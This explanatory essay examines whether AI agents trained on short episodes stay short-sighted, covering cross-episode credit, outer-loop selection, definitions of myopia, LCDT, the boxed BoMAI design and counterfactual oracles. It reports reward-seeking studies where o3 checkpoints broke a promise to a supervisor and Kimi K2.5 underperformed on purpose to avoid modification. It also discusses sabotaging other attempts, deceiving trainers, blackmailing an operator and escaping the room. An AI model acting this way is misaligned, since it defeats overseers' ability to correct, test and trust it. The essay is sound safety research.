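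When an agent works on files, its changes can survive from one attempt to the next. *ME-VLM* (2026) uses a separate environment for each attempt, starts it from a saved snapshot and discards or resets it afterwards, so that side effects can't leak into other attempts. This is stricter than context swapping because no attempt inherits the benefits of an earlier one. But it can be slow. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) trains an agent on phones, where a complete reset takes several minutes, so after most episodes the phone only returns to its home screen, and files and clipboard contents may persist. Even wiping the phone doesn't remove a post on social media, and *BunshinRL* (2026) likewise notes that restoring a workspace doesn't undo its communication with outside services.

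Persistence between attempts doesn't by itself mean that training rewards planning across them. If each attempt's update depended only on its own reward, an agent would get no credit for leaving its successor a helpful script. REINFORCE gave no credit for this kind of benefit.

Where an episode ends also depends on whether attempts can affect the standard by which training judges them. Many current methods compare several attempts at the same task and reinforce those that score above the group's average. *Spreadsheet-RL* (2026) warns that if attempts share one workbook, one can overwrite another's edits or corrupt the file that determines the reward. Suppose, hypothetically, that four attempts would each earn 1. The average is 1, so none scores above it. If one attempt ruins the other three files, it still earns 1 while the average drops to 1/4, and training reinforces it for being 3/4 above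 average. Training can therefore reward an attempt for sabotaging others, even when their sessions appear separate. *Spreadsheet-RL* prevents this by giving every attempt its own workbook.

Some developers deliberately join episodes together. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) introduces LaMer, which gives a language agent several tries at the same task and credits early tries for later success. The return for an action at step $t$ of try $n$ is

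$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}$$

where $g_t^{(n)}$ is the return from the rest of the present try, $g_0^{(m)}$ is the whole return from a later try, $N$ is the number of tries and $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ is the discount between them. Suppose the agent fails twice and then succeeds for a return of 1. If $\gamma_{\text{traj}} = 0.9$, every action in the first try gets credit of $0.9^2 = 0.81$. The purpose is to make the agent explore early, much as a programmer might spend a first attempt finding out how an unfamiliar library works. Each try looks like an episode, but the incentivized episode covers the whole series.

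Resetting the environment may also leave the agent's memory intact. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026), the task restarts each episode, but the record of all earlier attempts stays in the model's context. The agent can therefore learn from its last attempt without saving any files.

LaMer's formula makes its longer horizon explicit. When nobody has written down the incentives in a language model's training, the horizon it has absorbed is harder to discover, and recent tests address only part of that problem. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards a certain coding style and the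 company's leadership prefers the opposite. The other set reverses these preferences. Comparing the copies' behaviour shows which authority the model follows.

They applied this to checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones, and in some tests their honesty depended much more on whether they believed the grader rewarded it. As a check, they also applied the method to a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to exploit flaws in its scoring. The gap was 86 points for that model, compared with 33 for the unmodified one.

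This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to its grader, but it doesn't establish how far ahead the model's goals extend. A model would change its coding style to suit the grader whether its only goal was a good score on the present answer or it sought good scores now to gain influence later. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, from the same project, says that the results fit both explanations but that the first is more likely for current models. It proposes changing what a model believes about the grader's power over its long-term goals. If the model's behaviour then changes, its horizon probably extends past the present score.

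### Selection outside the training run

Population-based training is an example of an outer loop, a process that selects among learners while each is also learning. Carlsmith imagines 1,000 agents that each play 100 games of StarCraft, after which developers keep the one that does best in the last game. If an agent could sacrifice earlier games to improve its last one, this selection would favour agents that did so, even though training within each game might never reward the sacrifice.

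People can act as an outer loop without planning to. Researchers try several training methods, keep the ones that produce the best models and build on them, a habit nicknamed "grad student descent". They can base these choices on consequences that appear after a training run has ended. Updates within the six-month run can reflect only what happens during those six months, but a developer who drops the run's training method after a bad year in the market is selecting on outcomes over a longer period.

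Carlsmith expects these looser forms of selection to be weak enough to ignore when estimating the chance that a model schemes for power. They are likely to be weaker than gradient descent because choosing one model out of 1,000 conveys only about ten bits of information, or ten yes-or-no answers, while a training run makes a great many updates that can each adjust every parameter. Population-based training is more dangerous because it selects repeatedly and copies the trained parameters. How much an outer loop matters depends on how often selection happens, how many candidates there are, and whether the winner's parameters are carried forward.

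Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* states that we should expect AI systems to have motivations that lead to behaviour that causes those same motivations to be selected. On this view, reward in one episode is only one way for a motivation to be selected. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* applies the idea to a broader class of motivations, according to how much each would influence an AI system's behaviour. A motivation that got a model through the company's final review and into use could belong to this class even if it never improved a training score. A comment on *The behavioral selection model* adds that if models keep learning after release, it isn't clear when selection ends.

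Suppose a company releases two versions of an adviser like the one that helped someone decide about a job in another city. It assigns each user to one version for a month and keeps the version with the higher ratings in the last week. Although both versions learned from ratings of single conversations, one that makes people dependent on it in the first week may win because those people rate it more highly in the fourth. The company could use a form of context swapping, reassigning users at random for every conversation, so that both versions would share the higher ratings. The recommender experiment gives reason to doubt that this would be enough once the users have changed.

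### What a developer would have to inspect

Carlsmith recommends studying the details of the training process and running experiments. For the agent that patches the image library, the developer would start with the rule that updates the agent and find out which later rewards count towards a given edit, whether any sum of rewards continues into another session, and what the algorithm compares the total with. Comparing the total with an average over other sessions is harmless only if the agent can't influence those sessions.

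The developer then has to trace everything that survives a session, which can include files, running processes, saved conversations, accounts on outside services and the opinions of human reviewers. The code won't show all of this, and it won't show why the staff kept one checkpoint and discarded another, so the developer also needs a record of each selection, including how long after the agent's actions the evidence for it arrived.

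The developer could then run an experiment to look for pressure that the inspection missed. It might let the agent spend two minutes of each session saving a tool that would help only in the next session, and lower its reward for the lost time. One copy of the agent would train with its saved tools carried over, and another with the workspace wiped. If the copy that keeps its tools learns to save them more often than the other, its incentivized episode probably extends past the session. The developer should repeat the comparison with the company's usual checkpoint selection, and from many random starting points, since only a third of the Q-learning runs went wrong. Even after a negative result, the developer would need to repeat the test for each more capable agent. In the recommender simulation, the extra shift in users appeared only among the more accurate learners, so a weak agent could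 pass this test under the same training that teaches a stronger one to spend time preparing for its next session.

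## Myopic training and myopic agents

Suppose a developer has made all these checks and found that nothing after the 20-minute session can affect the updates to the agent that patches the image library. The training is then myopic, but the agent may not be, because agents with short and long objective horizons can submit the same patch. Researchers have defined a myopic agent's limit in several ways, and these definitions permit different behaviour.

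### Candidate definitions

Most of the definitions fit one formula. At step $t$, the agent chooses the action with the highest expected value of

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} w_k R_{t+k}$$

where $R_{t+k}$ is the reward $k$ steps ahead, or whatever else the agent values at that step, and $w_k$ is how much it counts now. The return that training adds up has the same form, but this sum describes what the trained agent is trying to obtain.

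*Open Problems with Myopia* calls an agent "time-limited myopic" if it counts only the next reward, which means its discount factor is zero. Smooth discounting gives later rewards progressively less weight, while a hard cutoff counts the next $M$ rewards in full and ignores the rest. Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) distinguishes per-step myopia, where the agent considers only the current step, from per-episode myopia, where it considers everything up to the end of the episode. An agent might also be myopic in the sense that it considers only the question it was asked.

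To compare them, suppose the library patch takes 40 commands and the reward arrives when the tests pass after the last one.

| Definition | Weights | What the agent does with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor zero, or per-step myopia | $w_1 = 1$, all others 0 | Has no preference among the first 39 commands unless someone scores each one |
| Smooth discounting, $\gamma = 0.99$ | $w_k = \gamma^{k-1}$ | Plans the whole patch, and gives a reward 100 commands ahead, in a later session, a weight of 0.37 |
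| Hard cutoff, $M = 10$ | $w_k = 1$ up to $k = 10$, then 0 | Plans the last ten commands, but has no reason to start by studying the code |
| Per-episode myopia | $w_k = 1$ until the session ends, then 0 | Plans the whole patch and has no reason to save a tool for the next session |
| Only the question asked | None | Writes a check that stops the crash, whether or not anyone will ever use it |

Smooth discounting is the weakest limit because the agent never becomes fully indifferent to later rewards. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward 100 steps ahead has a weight of only about 0.00003, but a reward 38,000 times as large would make up for that. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, all the rewards more than 100 steps ahead are together worth less than 0.0003, so the discount works as a bound only if rewards are capped. Even then, the agent has reason to seek lasting advantages. It would give up a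 reward of 1 now for an extra 0.2 at every later step, because $0.2 \times (0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = 1.8$.

A hard cutoff has a different weakness because it moves forward with time, while a per-episode agent's deadline stays fixed. An agent that always looks one day ahead has no reason today to copy a password that will be useful the day after tomorrow, but it will have a reason tomorrow.

Hubinger thinks per-episode myopia would be very hard to enforce. Once an agent plans several steps ahead, an inspector has to find out whether its planning extends past the end of the episode. Under per-step myopia, the inspector only has to detect whether the agent plans ahead at all, which seems easier. But someone else then has to judge each command, and debugging is hard to judge one command at a time.

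"Only the question asked" doesn't mention time. Carlsmith gives a similar example, a model that cares whether its response is honest but doesn't care what the response causes. Such a model could answer questions about the distant future. If someone asked whether the new check will slow down web browsers in five years, the model would have to think five years ahead, but it wouldn't prefer one answer for its effects. This is the most attractive definition for advice, but it is easy to word wrongly. "Solve the problem I was given" seems to concern only the question asked, yet an agent that wants the problem to be solved could still want that long after its time runs out.

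### How short training can produce long goals

Carlsmith illustrates the gap between training and goals with an agent trained to collect gold coins. Say each episode lasts ten minutes. The agent might learn to want coins within the episode, or it might learn to want coins over all time. If it doesn't know that other episodes exist, or rarely has to choose between coins now and coins later, both goals produce the same behaviour and earn the same reward. Training then doesn't favour either goal, although only the second gives the agent a reason to want coins, tools or influence that it would get next year.

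This is the first of Carlsmith's two sources of beyond-episode goals. The agent develops the goal independently of any plan to get reward, and pursuing it happens to do well in training. Later, the agent may learn that it is a model in training, which researchers call situational awareness. It could then work out that it will collect more coins overall if the developers don't modify it, and earn high reward to protect its goal. Carlsmith calls this playing the training game.

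In the second case, training lengthens the goal's time horizon because a longer-term goal makes the agent play the training game. Suppose a scientific assistant has learned to satisfy its curiosity during the episode, which earns it less than the maximum reward. Training could correct the goal directly, or it could extend the goal's horizon. An agent that wanted to satisfy its curiosity over the next century might do exactly what the developers reward so that it survives to pursue that goal, and this would also raise its reward.

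Carlsmith's main reason to expect the first kind is that goals don't have time limits by default. A model given five minutes for each maths problem may still care about the problem after the five minutes are up. But training penalizes some forms of this concern. A model that spends its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within a century gets no reward, even if the letter is the better way to get it solved.

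Developers can also test for long-term goals by offering the agent fewer coins now in exchange for more later, and penalizing it for accepting. Carlsmith thinks this could work well before the agent has situational awareness. Once it does, an agent with long-term goals might refuse the offer because it recognizes the test.

Time limits may also fail to carry over from training to use. An agent can learn to finish within 100 clicks without learning anything about hours or days. The library agent might keep to its 40 commands after release, but one of those commands could start a program that runs for a year.

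The second source requires more of the training process. Gradient descent makes very small changes, and each has to raise the reward. If the assistant's curiosity extends over an hour instead of ten minutes, it may still have no way to escape modification within the hour, so it gains nothing by playing along. Carlsmith compares this to adjusting the brain of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future. It is hard to think of a tiny adjustment that would make him devote himself to the distant future. Carlsmith doesn't rule out the process, since people once had similar doubts about the evolution of eyes. The first source still seems more likely, because it requires only that training fail to separate two goals.

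Carlsmith suspects that a model trained on month-long episodes would be more inclined to care about the indefinite future than one trained on five-minute episodes, because it would have more practice thinking about distant consequences. He admits that this is partly a hazy intuition. A month-long episode puts no more direct pressure on a model to care about the year five trillion than a five-minute one does.

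### The button

Even an agent that cares only about the present step can act as if it cared about later ones. *Open Problems with Myopia* gives the example of a button that earns an agent +1 in this episode and causes a reward of −10 in the next. A time-limited myopic agent should press it, because pressing raises its own reward by 1 whatever happened before. If every agent presses, each one after the first gets −9, whereas all of them would get 0 if none pressed.

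The agent is meant to press the button, just as agents were meant to defect in the test by Krueger and colleagues. A deceptive agent gives up immediate gains for later ones when it suppresses its own aims during training to pursue them after release. An agent that reliably presses the button makes the opposite trade, so it would have no motive to wait.

It can go wrong when an agent reasons about other instances. The agents at different steps think alike and know it. An agent might reason that if it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained too, so it would get 0 instead of −9. It therefore refrains for its own immediate benefit. In this reasoning, known as superrationality, the agent treats its own choice as evidence about its predecessor's choice. An agent that considers only what its action causes would press, because it can't change what its predecessor did.

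An agent's uncertainty about which step it is at can have the same effect. Suppose pressing instead makes every agent after step 1,000 lose 10. The agent gains 1 by pressing but loses 10 if it is one of those later agents, so it should refrain if it thinks the chance of that is more than 10%. Similarly, an AI system that can't tell whether it is in training or in use might behave deceptively in case the benefit of doing so is available now.

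*Open Problems with Myopia* also applies this to a prisoner's dilemma between two short-sighted players. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and −1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. If the game has a 50% chance of swapping their actions, each gets an average of 0.5 when only one cooperates. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does, since it earns 1 instead of 0.5 if the other cooperates and 0.5 instead of −1 if the other defects.

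In a stranger case, an agent chooses between two buttons. The first ends the environment and gives the agent +1, and the second gives the agent -1 and its predecessor +10. The agent might press the second, even though it already exists and seems better off pressing the first. It might suspect that it is in a simulation its predecessor is running to decide whether to let it exist, and that pressing the second would improve its chances. A deployed model could defer to the goals of earlier versions for the same reason.

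Another problem, which doesn't depend on this reasoning, is that an agent could have the myopic goal "do not press the button". Any behaviour is optimal for some myopic goal, such as one that values each action the agent takes at 1 and every alternative at 0. Knowing that an agent is myopic is therefore never enough to show that it is safe. *Open Problems with Myopia* considers such goals unlikely in practice, because "do well in training" is more complicated than most things developers train for.

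A commenter on the essay argues that ordinary reinforcement learning should teach reward-seeking agents to reject these bargains, as long as selection works on individual actions. Krueger and colleagues found that selecting among whole agents can teach the opposite. The commenter's argument seems right for the button, where refraining means less reward right away. It is less reassuring about deception, because a deceptive agent that performs well in training gives up no reward, so the updates that would teach an agent to press the button wouldn't correct the deception.

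### Imitation and forecasts

*Open Problems with Myopia* uses an imitator as its standard example of a time-limited myopic agent. At each step, the imitator tries to do what a person would do. It wouldn't give someone a simple plan just to make that person easier to imitate later. But people plan ahead. A good maintainer of the image library may spend an afternoon on changes that will help in three years. An agent that copied the maintainer one command at a time would make the same changes, even though it was only trying to match the next command.

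How dangerous this is depends on whom the agent imitates and how well. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a hypothetical agent that sees a person buy paperclips, concludes that people accumulate paperclips, and turns the universe into them. Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, is more optimistic about accurate imitation. He told Kraus in a 2024 interview that an imitator may need to be smarter than a human to predict a person well, but its output will advance a goal only about as well as that person could. He added that further training towards another objective might lead the imitator to use its extra intelligence.

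Myopic training can also produce a model that looks beyond the episode if the reward depends on forecasts. For example, a company might reward a model today for decisions that its staff expect to raise next year's profit. Carlsmith points out that if the model learns to aim at the profit itself, the staff's forecasts, rather than the length of the episode, limit how far ahead it looks. The model may instead learn only to impress the staff, which is a short-sighted aim but not the one they wanted.

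The library agent could be in this position if a reviewer scores each patch by how many crashes they expect it to prevent next year. The feedback horizon is one day, but the agent may do best by forecasting the year's crashes itself and choosing edits that lower the forecast. Carlsmith adds that forecasts are a noisy guide. An evaluator might correctly predict that a company will be successful in three years but not notice that its success will harm other people, so the reward doesn't distinguish a model that would avoid the harm from one that wouldn't. MONA, a training method that David Lindner of Google DeepMind discussed with Filan (2025), uses a human judgment of whether an action is good in the long run and limits what else can influence the update.

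### Definitions based on what the agent can influence

Given these examples, a count of steps may be the wrong basis for a definition. Abram Demski looked for a more general one in two essays from 2019, *Partial Agency* and *Defining Myopia*. He started from the idea that a system can optimize through some causal routes and not others. For example, we want a forecaster to adjust its forecasts to fit the world without changing the world to make them come true.

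We can use game theory to define myopia exactly by treating each decision as a separate player with its own score. A system is then myopic if every decision is the best one for its own score, holding the others fixed. In the button environment, this means every agent presses the button and nearly all of them get −9. On this view, we can recognize a myopic system when it passes up a set of choices that would raise every decision's score.

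The definition requires each decision to be the best for its own score, but it doesn't limit what the scores measure. An agent editing the image library could meet it if each edit were scored on the next test result, but also if each edit were scored on the library's reliability in ten years, and nobody would call the agent short-sighted in the second case. The definition also covers only which action the agent takes, not its reasons, so an agent that presses the button to appear harmless would satisfy it.

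Another approach restricts the agent's reasoning. *Open Problems with Myopia* proposes a "dumb decision theory" for agents that always defect against their copies, always believe they know who they are, and never turn themselves into a different kind of agent. Causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes, comes close, but a causal agent has a motive to modify itself because it would do better in many situations if it reasoned differently. One commenter also doubts that an agent can be made to always believe it knows who it is, because it would have to be sure that it isn't in a simulation and that no other intelligence arranged for its creators to exist, and nobody can shape an AI system's beliefs so precisely.

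Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger went further in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021). The letters stand for "lonely causal decision theory". An LCDT agent chooses as follows:

1. It draws a diagram of what its decision might cause.
2. It deletes every arrow from its decision to a decision by another agent, including people and its own later self.
3. It assumes that those agents will behave as it expected before it considered its options.
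4. It picks the action with the best consequences in the altered diagram.

Such an agent has no reason to deceive anyone, because in its diagram its actions can't affect anyone's decisions. It also has no reason to bargain with its later self. While working on the library patch, it expects its edits to change the files and the test results but not the reviewer's verdict, so it wouldn't disguise a bad patch to get it accepted.

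A myopic agent wouldn't explain a good patch to the reviewer either. Advice is a more serious problem, since an agent that thinks it can't affect anyone's decision has no reason to help a person choose between two jobs. Shimi and Hubinger propose having the agent simulate something useful, such as a group of people working on the question, and output what they would write. But this brings back the problem of imitation, because the simulated people can plan far ahead and try to influence the reader.

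LCDT also makes the agent act on a false model of the world. The agent predicts that the reviewer will accept a patch at the usual rate even if the patch deletes half the library. Someone must decide which parts of the world count as agents, and it isn't obvious whether an automated test system that uses a language model does. If the agent comes to represent the reviewer as a complicated mechanism rather than as an agent, the deleted arrow returns. LCDT doesn't limit how far ahead the agent plans, either. An LCDT agent whose goal was to keep the files intact for ten years could plan to take over the servers that store them, as long as its plan depended on machines and not on people's decisions.

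Nobody has shown how to train an agent to reason this way. A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* thinks it is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to produce short-sighted thinking by rewarding short-sighted behaviour, at least until researchers better understand which kinds of agents tend to result from training. The commenter favours acting on the model's internal mechanisms instead.

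### Tests on reward-seeking models

Højmark and colleagues found an example of sensitivity to the present score in a late OpenAI checkpoint. They asked it for a random odd number and included what looked like a stray block of data indicating that the grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper on this work, reports an honesty test in which a model promises its supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then finds that it can't finish a coding task without it. A late checkpoint broke the promise in 87% of runs after learning from invented documents that the grader rewards finished tasks, and in 9% after learning that the grader rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the difference was small. Like the coding-style results, these figures fit both a model that seeks only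 a high score now and one that seeks high scores to gain influence later.

*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* describes an experiment that came closer to testing an incentive from outside the episode. The researchers wanted to know whether Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, would deliberately do badly on a test to protect itself, so they used invented documents to teach it that developers would remove some of its knowledge if it scored too well. The model did sometimes underperform on purpose, but its written reasoning unexpectedly indicated that it believed the removal had already happened and that it was no longer clever enough to do well. It may therefore have been trying to act in character for its supposed present state rather than to protect its future.

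A cleaner experiment would hold the present grader fixed and change only a later incentive. Researchers could teach two copies of the library agent that today's grader scores two coding styles equally, but that next month's training run will reward models that used one of those styles today. Each copy would learn that a different style will be rewarded. If the copies then choose different styles, the later reward is influencing them. If they don't, the researchers would still have to check that the models had understood and remembered what they were taught. The Kimi result shows that this check is necessary.

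### A definition for regulators

Lawmakers might want to restrict far-sighted agents before anyone has perfected such tests. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and strictly control the resources needed to build them. The paper defines such an agent as an algorithm designed to make plans and to prefer one plan over another when it expects the first to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. Cohen's central example is a reinforcement-learning agent optimized for competence at long-term goals.

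Because the definition is about design, a regulator could check part of it. They could read the training code to find the discount factor and episode length, and ask what the evaluators try to predict when they assign rewards. The evaluators' predictions matter because the model that learns from forecasts of next year's profit has short episodes but a long-term purpose. The regulator would also need a number for "long", since the definition as Kraus read it doesn't contain one.

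But the design doesn't determine the agent's goal. If its developers designed the coin collector for ten-minute episodes, it falls outside the definition even though its goal became collecting coins for all time, the kind of goal that worries Cohen and colleagues. The phrase "when it expects" refers to the agent's own reasoning, which the developer's documents can't establish.

Testing the finished agent may not help either. An agent capable of escaping human control could recognize the test and behave well until its release, and giving it a real opportunity to escape would be reckless. Cohen therefore told Kraus that the law should use proxies for capability, such as a list of dangerous abilities and an estimate of the computing power needed to produce them. He would exempt agents that only imitate people. He called a computing-power threshold crude and wasn't optimistic about separating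 dangerous agents precisely from harmless ones, so the law would also stop some harmless agents.

*Position* (2025), a paper on regulating AI agents by their autonomous action sequences, argues that training compute is a poor guide when an agent gets much of its ability from computation during use. Sequences of autonomous actions are easier to observe than goals, because a regulator can count how many steps an agent takes without human involvement. However, they indicate task duration, not the objective horizon.

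## Sealing a task off from the outside world

An agent that optimizes only the next 20 minutes of reward can still use power it can get within five minutes, such as control over the computer that records its score. Another approach keeps the short objective and adds a barrier around the episode, so that the agent cannot change its reward by way of the outside world before the episode ends.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter developed this idea into a design called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI) in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). They presented it as the first algorithm they knew of that, in the limit, is indifferent to gaining power in the outside world. They added two variants in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021).

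### The room and the door

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step the agent prints a short text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode has $m$ steps. At step $j$ of episode $i$, the agent chooses its actions to maximize the reward it expects from the rest of that episode:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_{(i,j)} + r_{(i,j+1)} + \dots + r_{(i,m-1)}\right]$$

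This is per-episode myopia, and the algorithm has it by construction instead of acquiring it through training.

The operator can leave early by pressing a button that opens the door. Before the door opens, the computer ends the episode and sets the reward for every remaining step to 0. If an episode has 40 steps and the operator leaves after 25, the last 15 rewards are 0 whatever happens outside. Every episode has a time limit, and the next episode begins only when an operator starts it and the door locks again.

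The argument that outside power is useless to this agent has four steps:

1. The agent chooses actions only to maximize its reward in the current episode.
2. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, which ends the episode.
3. By then, the agent has received all its rewards for the episode.
4. Changing the outside world in any particular way therefore can't help it get more reward.

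The agent may still benefit from influencing the operator, who types the rewards. Cohen and colleagues accept this, and claim only that any power the agent sought would be confined to the room. A program could give the rewards for simple tasks, but nobody knows how to write one that can judge a research proposal, so the operator is there to do that rather than to act as a safeguard.

The second step requires a room that no information can leave, and the 2021 paper describes one. The operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete shells, with a near-vacuum in each gap between the layers, and types by blocking laser beams. If air leaks into either vacuum during an episode, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the room. Cohen and colleagues think a large company could afford to build this. They also consider whether the operator could signal to someone outside by blocking neutrinos,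 and conclude that a person stops only about one every few years.

### What the agent has to learn

BoMAI starts without the assumption that the room is sealed. It has a vast collection of world-models, each a program that predicts what the operator will type and what reward will follow, and it gives more weight to the ones that predict well. At the start of each episode, it takes the model with the most weight and finds the plan that would earn the most reward if that model were true.

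In some episodes a human mentor, who is a different person from the operator, chooses the actions instead of the agent. This is more likely when the agent expects to learn more from it. The amount to learn is finite, so the probability falls to zero over time.

The human-level performance theorem compares the expected reward in episode $i$ under BoMAI, $V_i^{B}$, with the expected reward if the mentor chose every action, $V_i^{h}$:

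$$\liminf_{i \to \infty}\left(V_i^{B} - V_i^{h}\right) \ge 0 \quad \text{with probability 1}$$

This means the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, to within any margin, however small. The main assumption is that the agent's world-models include the true description of the environment, and that the ways it thinks the mentor might choose actions include the true one. Cohen and colleagues speculate that BoMAI will do far better than the mentor, because people don't learn everything they could from what they see.

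The safety argument is harder because the agent acts on what it believes about its reward. The operator types the reward, which is then stored in the computer's memory. One world-model might predict what the operator types, while another predicts what the memory holds. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the two models make the same predictions for every episode so far, and the agent can't tell them apart from experience. If the agent believes the second model, it might expect to gain by tricking the operator into leaving the room and then starting something that later alters the memory. The agent wouldn't believe the four-step argument, even though the argument would still be true of the real room.

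Cohen and colleagues try to exclude such models through the prior, the weights that the agent gives its world-models before it has seen anything. Each model has a small working memory that it can use during an episode, and an unlimited one that it can use only between episodes, when it can't output rewards. The prior multiplies a model's weight by

$$\beta^{\text{Space}}, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1$$

where Space measures how much memory the model has for use during an episode. With $\beta = 1/2$, a model that needs ten extra units of memory starts with about a thousandth of the weight. A model that tracks the outside world during the episode has to fit it into the small memory. A cheaper model can treat the outside world as frozen and update it after the door opens, and an agent that plans with such a model sees nothing to gain outside.

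In the safety theorem, a world-model is benign if the reward it represents doesn't depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in the same episode. The theorem states that as $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1. It assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer and that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more space than the true one.

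Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence of this space requirement in ten simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole and walking on two legs. Successful agents generally used wider neural networks for tasks with more variables. The widest layer had 20 units for a task with two variables, and 400 and 1,600 units for two tasks with 24. This is weak support, and the researchers don't claim to settle the matter. Walking has more variables than balancing a pole but is also harder, whereas the assumption compares models of the same room with and without the world around it.

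The theorem also doesn't give a time by which the agent becomes safe. Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to learn early that an open door means no more reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there, but they admit this argument is informal. A more severe space penalty might prolong the risky period by making the agent slower to accept a true but complicated model.

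Nobody can run BoMAI. To be sure of including the true model of the world, its collection has to contain something like every computable model, so the agent would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. BoMAI's designers call it "wildly intractable" and hope that its features will carry over to practical systems, much as game-playing programs drew on earlier theory. But neither theorem would apply to a neural network trained in the same room, because it would be a different kind of agent. It might learn to pursue reward over all time, as the coin collector might learn to pursue coins.

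### The minister's question in the room

Suppose BoMAI worked as intended and a finance ministry used it to decide on the land tax. The operator brings the question and a disk of housing data into the room, locks the door and discusses drafts with the agent for an hour. The operator then scores the final paragraph, the episode ends, and the operator takes the paragraph to the minister. The paragraph may still affect housing for fifty years, because the locked room delays its effects by an hour but doesn't limit how far they reach.

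The agent has no incentive to shape these effects. It wouldn't slip in a recommendation that the ministry buy more computers, because the computers would arrive after its last reward. But it has no incentive to avoid harm either. If two drafts would please the operator equally but one would ruin thousands of older owners, the agent would be indifferent between them.

The agent does have an incentive to convince the operator, which leads to correct advice only as far as the operator can recognize correct advice. Cohen and colleagues consider this problem manageable, because people can try again after a mistake as long as the agent isn't seeking power. They suggest that the operator ask in the next episode for the best argument that the proposal will fail, and so become a better judge. This would probably work for a faulty proof, but a mistake in tax policy might take ten years to notice and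 longer to reverse.

The 2021 variants address this weakness. One puts two agents in the room to argue opposite sides, and both lose if the door opens before the debate ends. The other scores the agent by how well its explanations help the operator predict events. If the operator then assigns an event probability $c$, the agent scores $\log c$ if the event happens and $\log(1-c)$ if it doesn't. The agent predicts events as if its own actions couldn't affect them, so it has no reason to rig the results. This could help with a forecast of next year's rents, but for effects fifty years away, the agent would have very few past results to learn from.

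The agent could also blackmail the operator by threatening to cause damage outside unless it receives a high reward. It would have no reason to withdraw the threat afterwards because it doesn't care what happens outside. Cohen and colleagues reply that the agent could act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing once there. This is a good answer to an open threat, but it helps less if the operator unknowingly carries out harmful instructions hidden in what looks like ordinary advice.

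In the image library example, the agent could write the 20-minute patch for a copy of the library and test it on a set of damaged files, and the operator could take the result away. But the agent couldn't submit the patch to the live project, watch for new crashes or undo the change if hospital viewers began to fail. A reviewer's verdict the next day couldn't count towards the reward unless the reviewer joined the operator in the room. The agent could learn from crash reports the operator brought to a later episode, but during the original episode its only reason to prevent those crashes would have been to please the operator. The room also excludes negotiation, live customer support and research that requires searching the internet.

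### An oracle rewarded only when nobody reads its answer

Advice and forecasting need only a system that answers questions, which AI safety researchers call an oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume that such a system is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one possible answer would persuade people to release it. Their "counterfactual oracle" works as follows:

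1. Someone asks a question, and the oracle writes an answer.
2. A random process with a small probability causes an "erasure", which hides the answer from everyone.
3. Without an erasure, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.
4. After an erasure, an automated system waits for the real result and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

The reward is

$$R = I_E \, S(F, o)$$

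where $I_E$ is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise, $F$ is the quantity in question, $o$ is the oracle's answer and $S$ is a score for accuracy, such as $-(F-o)^2$. The best answer is the expected value of $F$ given that nobody reads the answer. An answer that manipulates its readers earns nothing, because the oracle gets no reward whenever it has readers.

Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have made 6, a published forecast of 6 raises the profit to $0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 6 = 7.8$, so the forecast is wrong by 1.8. The network's error on unread forecasts fell to zero, but its published forecasts stayed wrong by amounts like this. An oracle rewarded for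 accurate published forecasts would instead forecast 10.5, which would be correct once published, since $0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 10.5 = 10.5$.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains the result by tracing what influences the oracle's reward. The actual state of the world doesn't, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the world. The oracle's error can even be useful because, as *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out, someone who asks about future risks wants people to act on the warning and keep it from coming true. That paper also describes a version in which the erasures happen only in the oracle's planning model, so nobody has to discard real answers.

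The counterfactual oracle can have a much longer feedback horizon than BoMAI, because its scorer can wait years for a result, while BoMAI's rewards must arrive before the door opens. The oracle is also scored against facts instead of an operator's opinion, but those facts have to become available even after the oracle's answer is erased. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, the oracle is asked whether a medical treatment will work, and someone must test the treatment even though nobody has read the answer.

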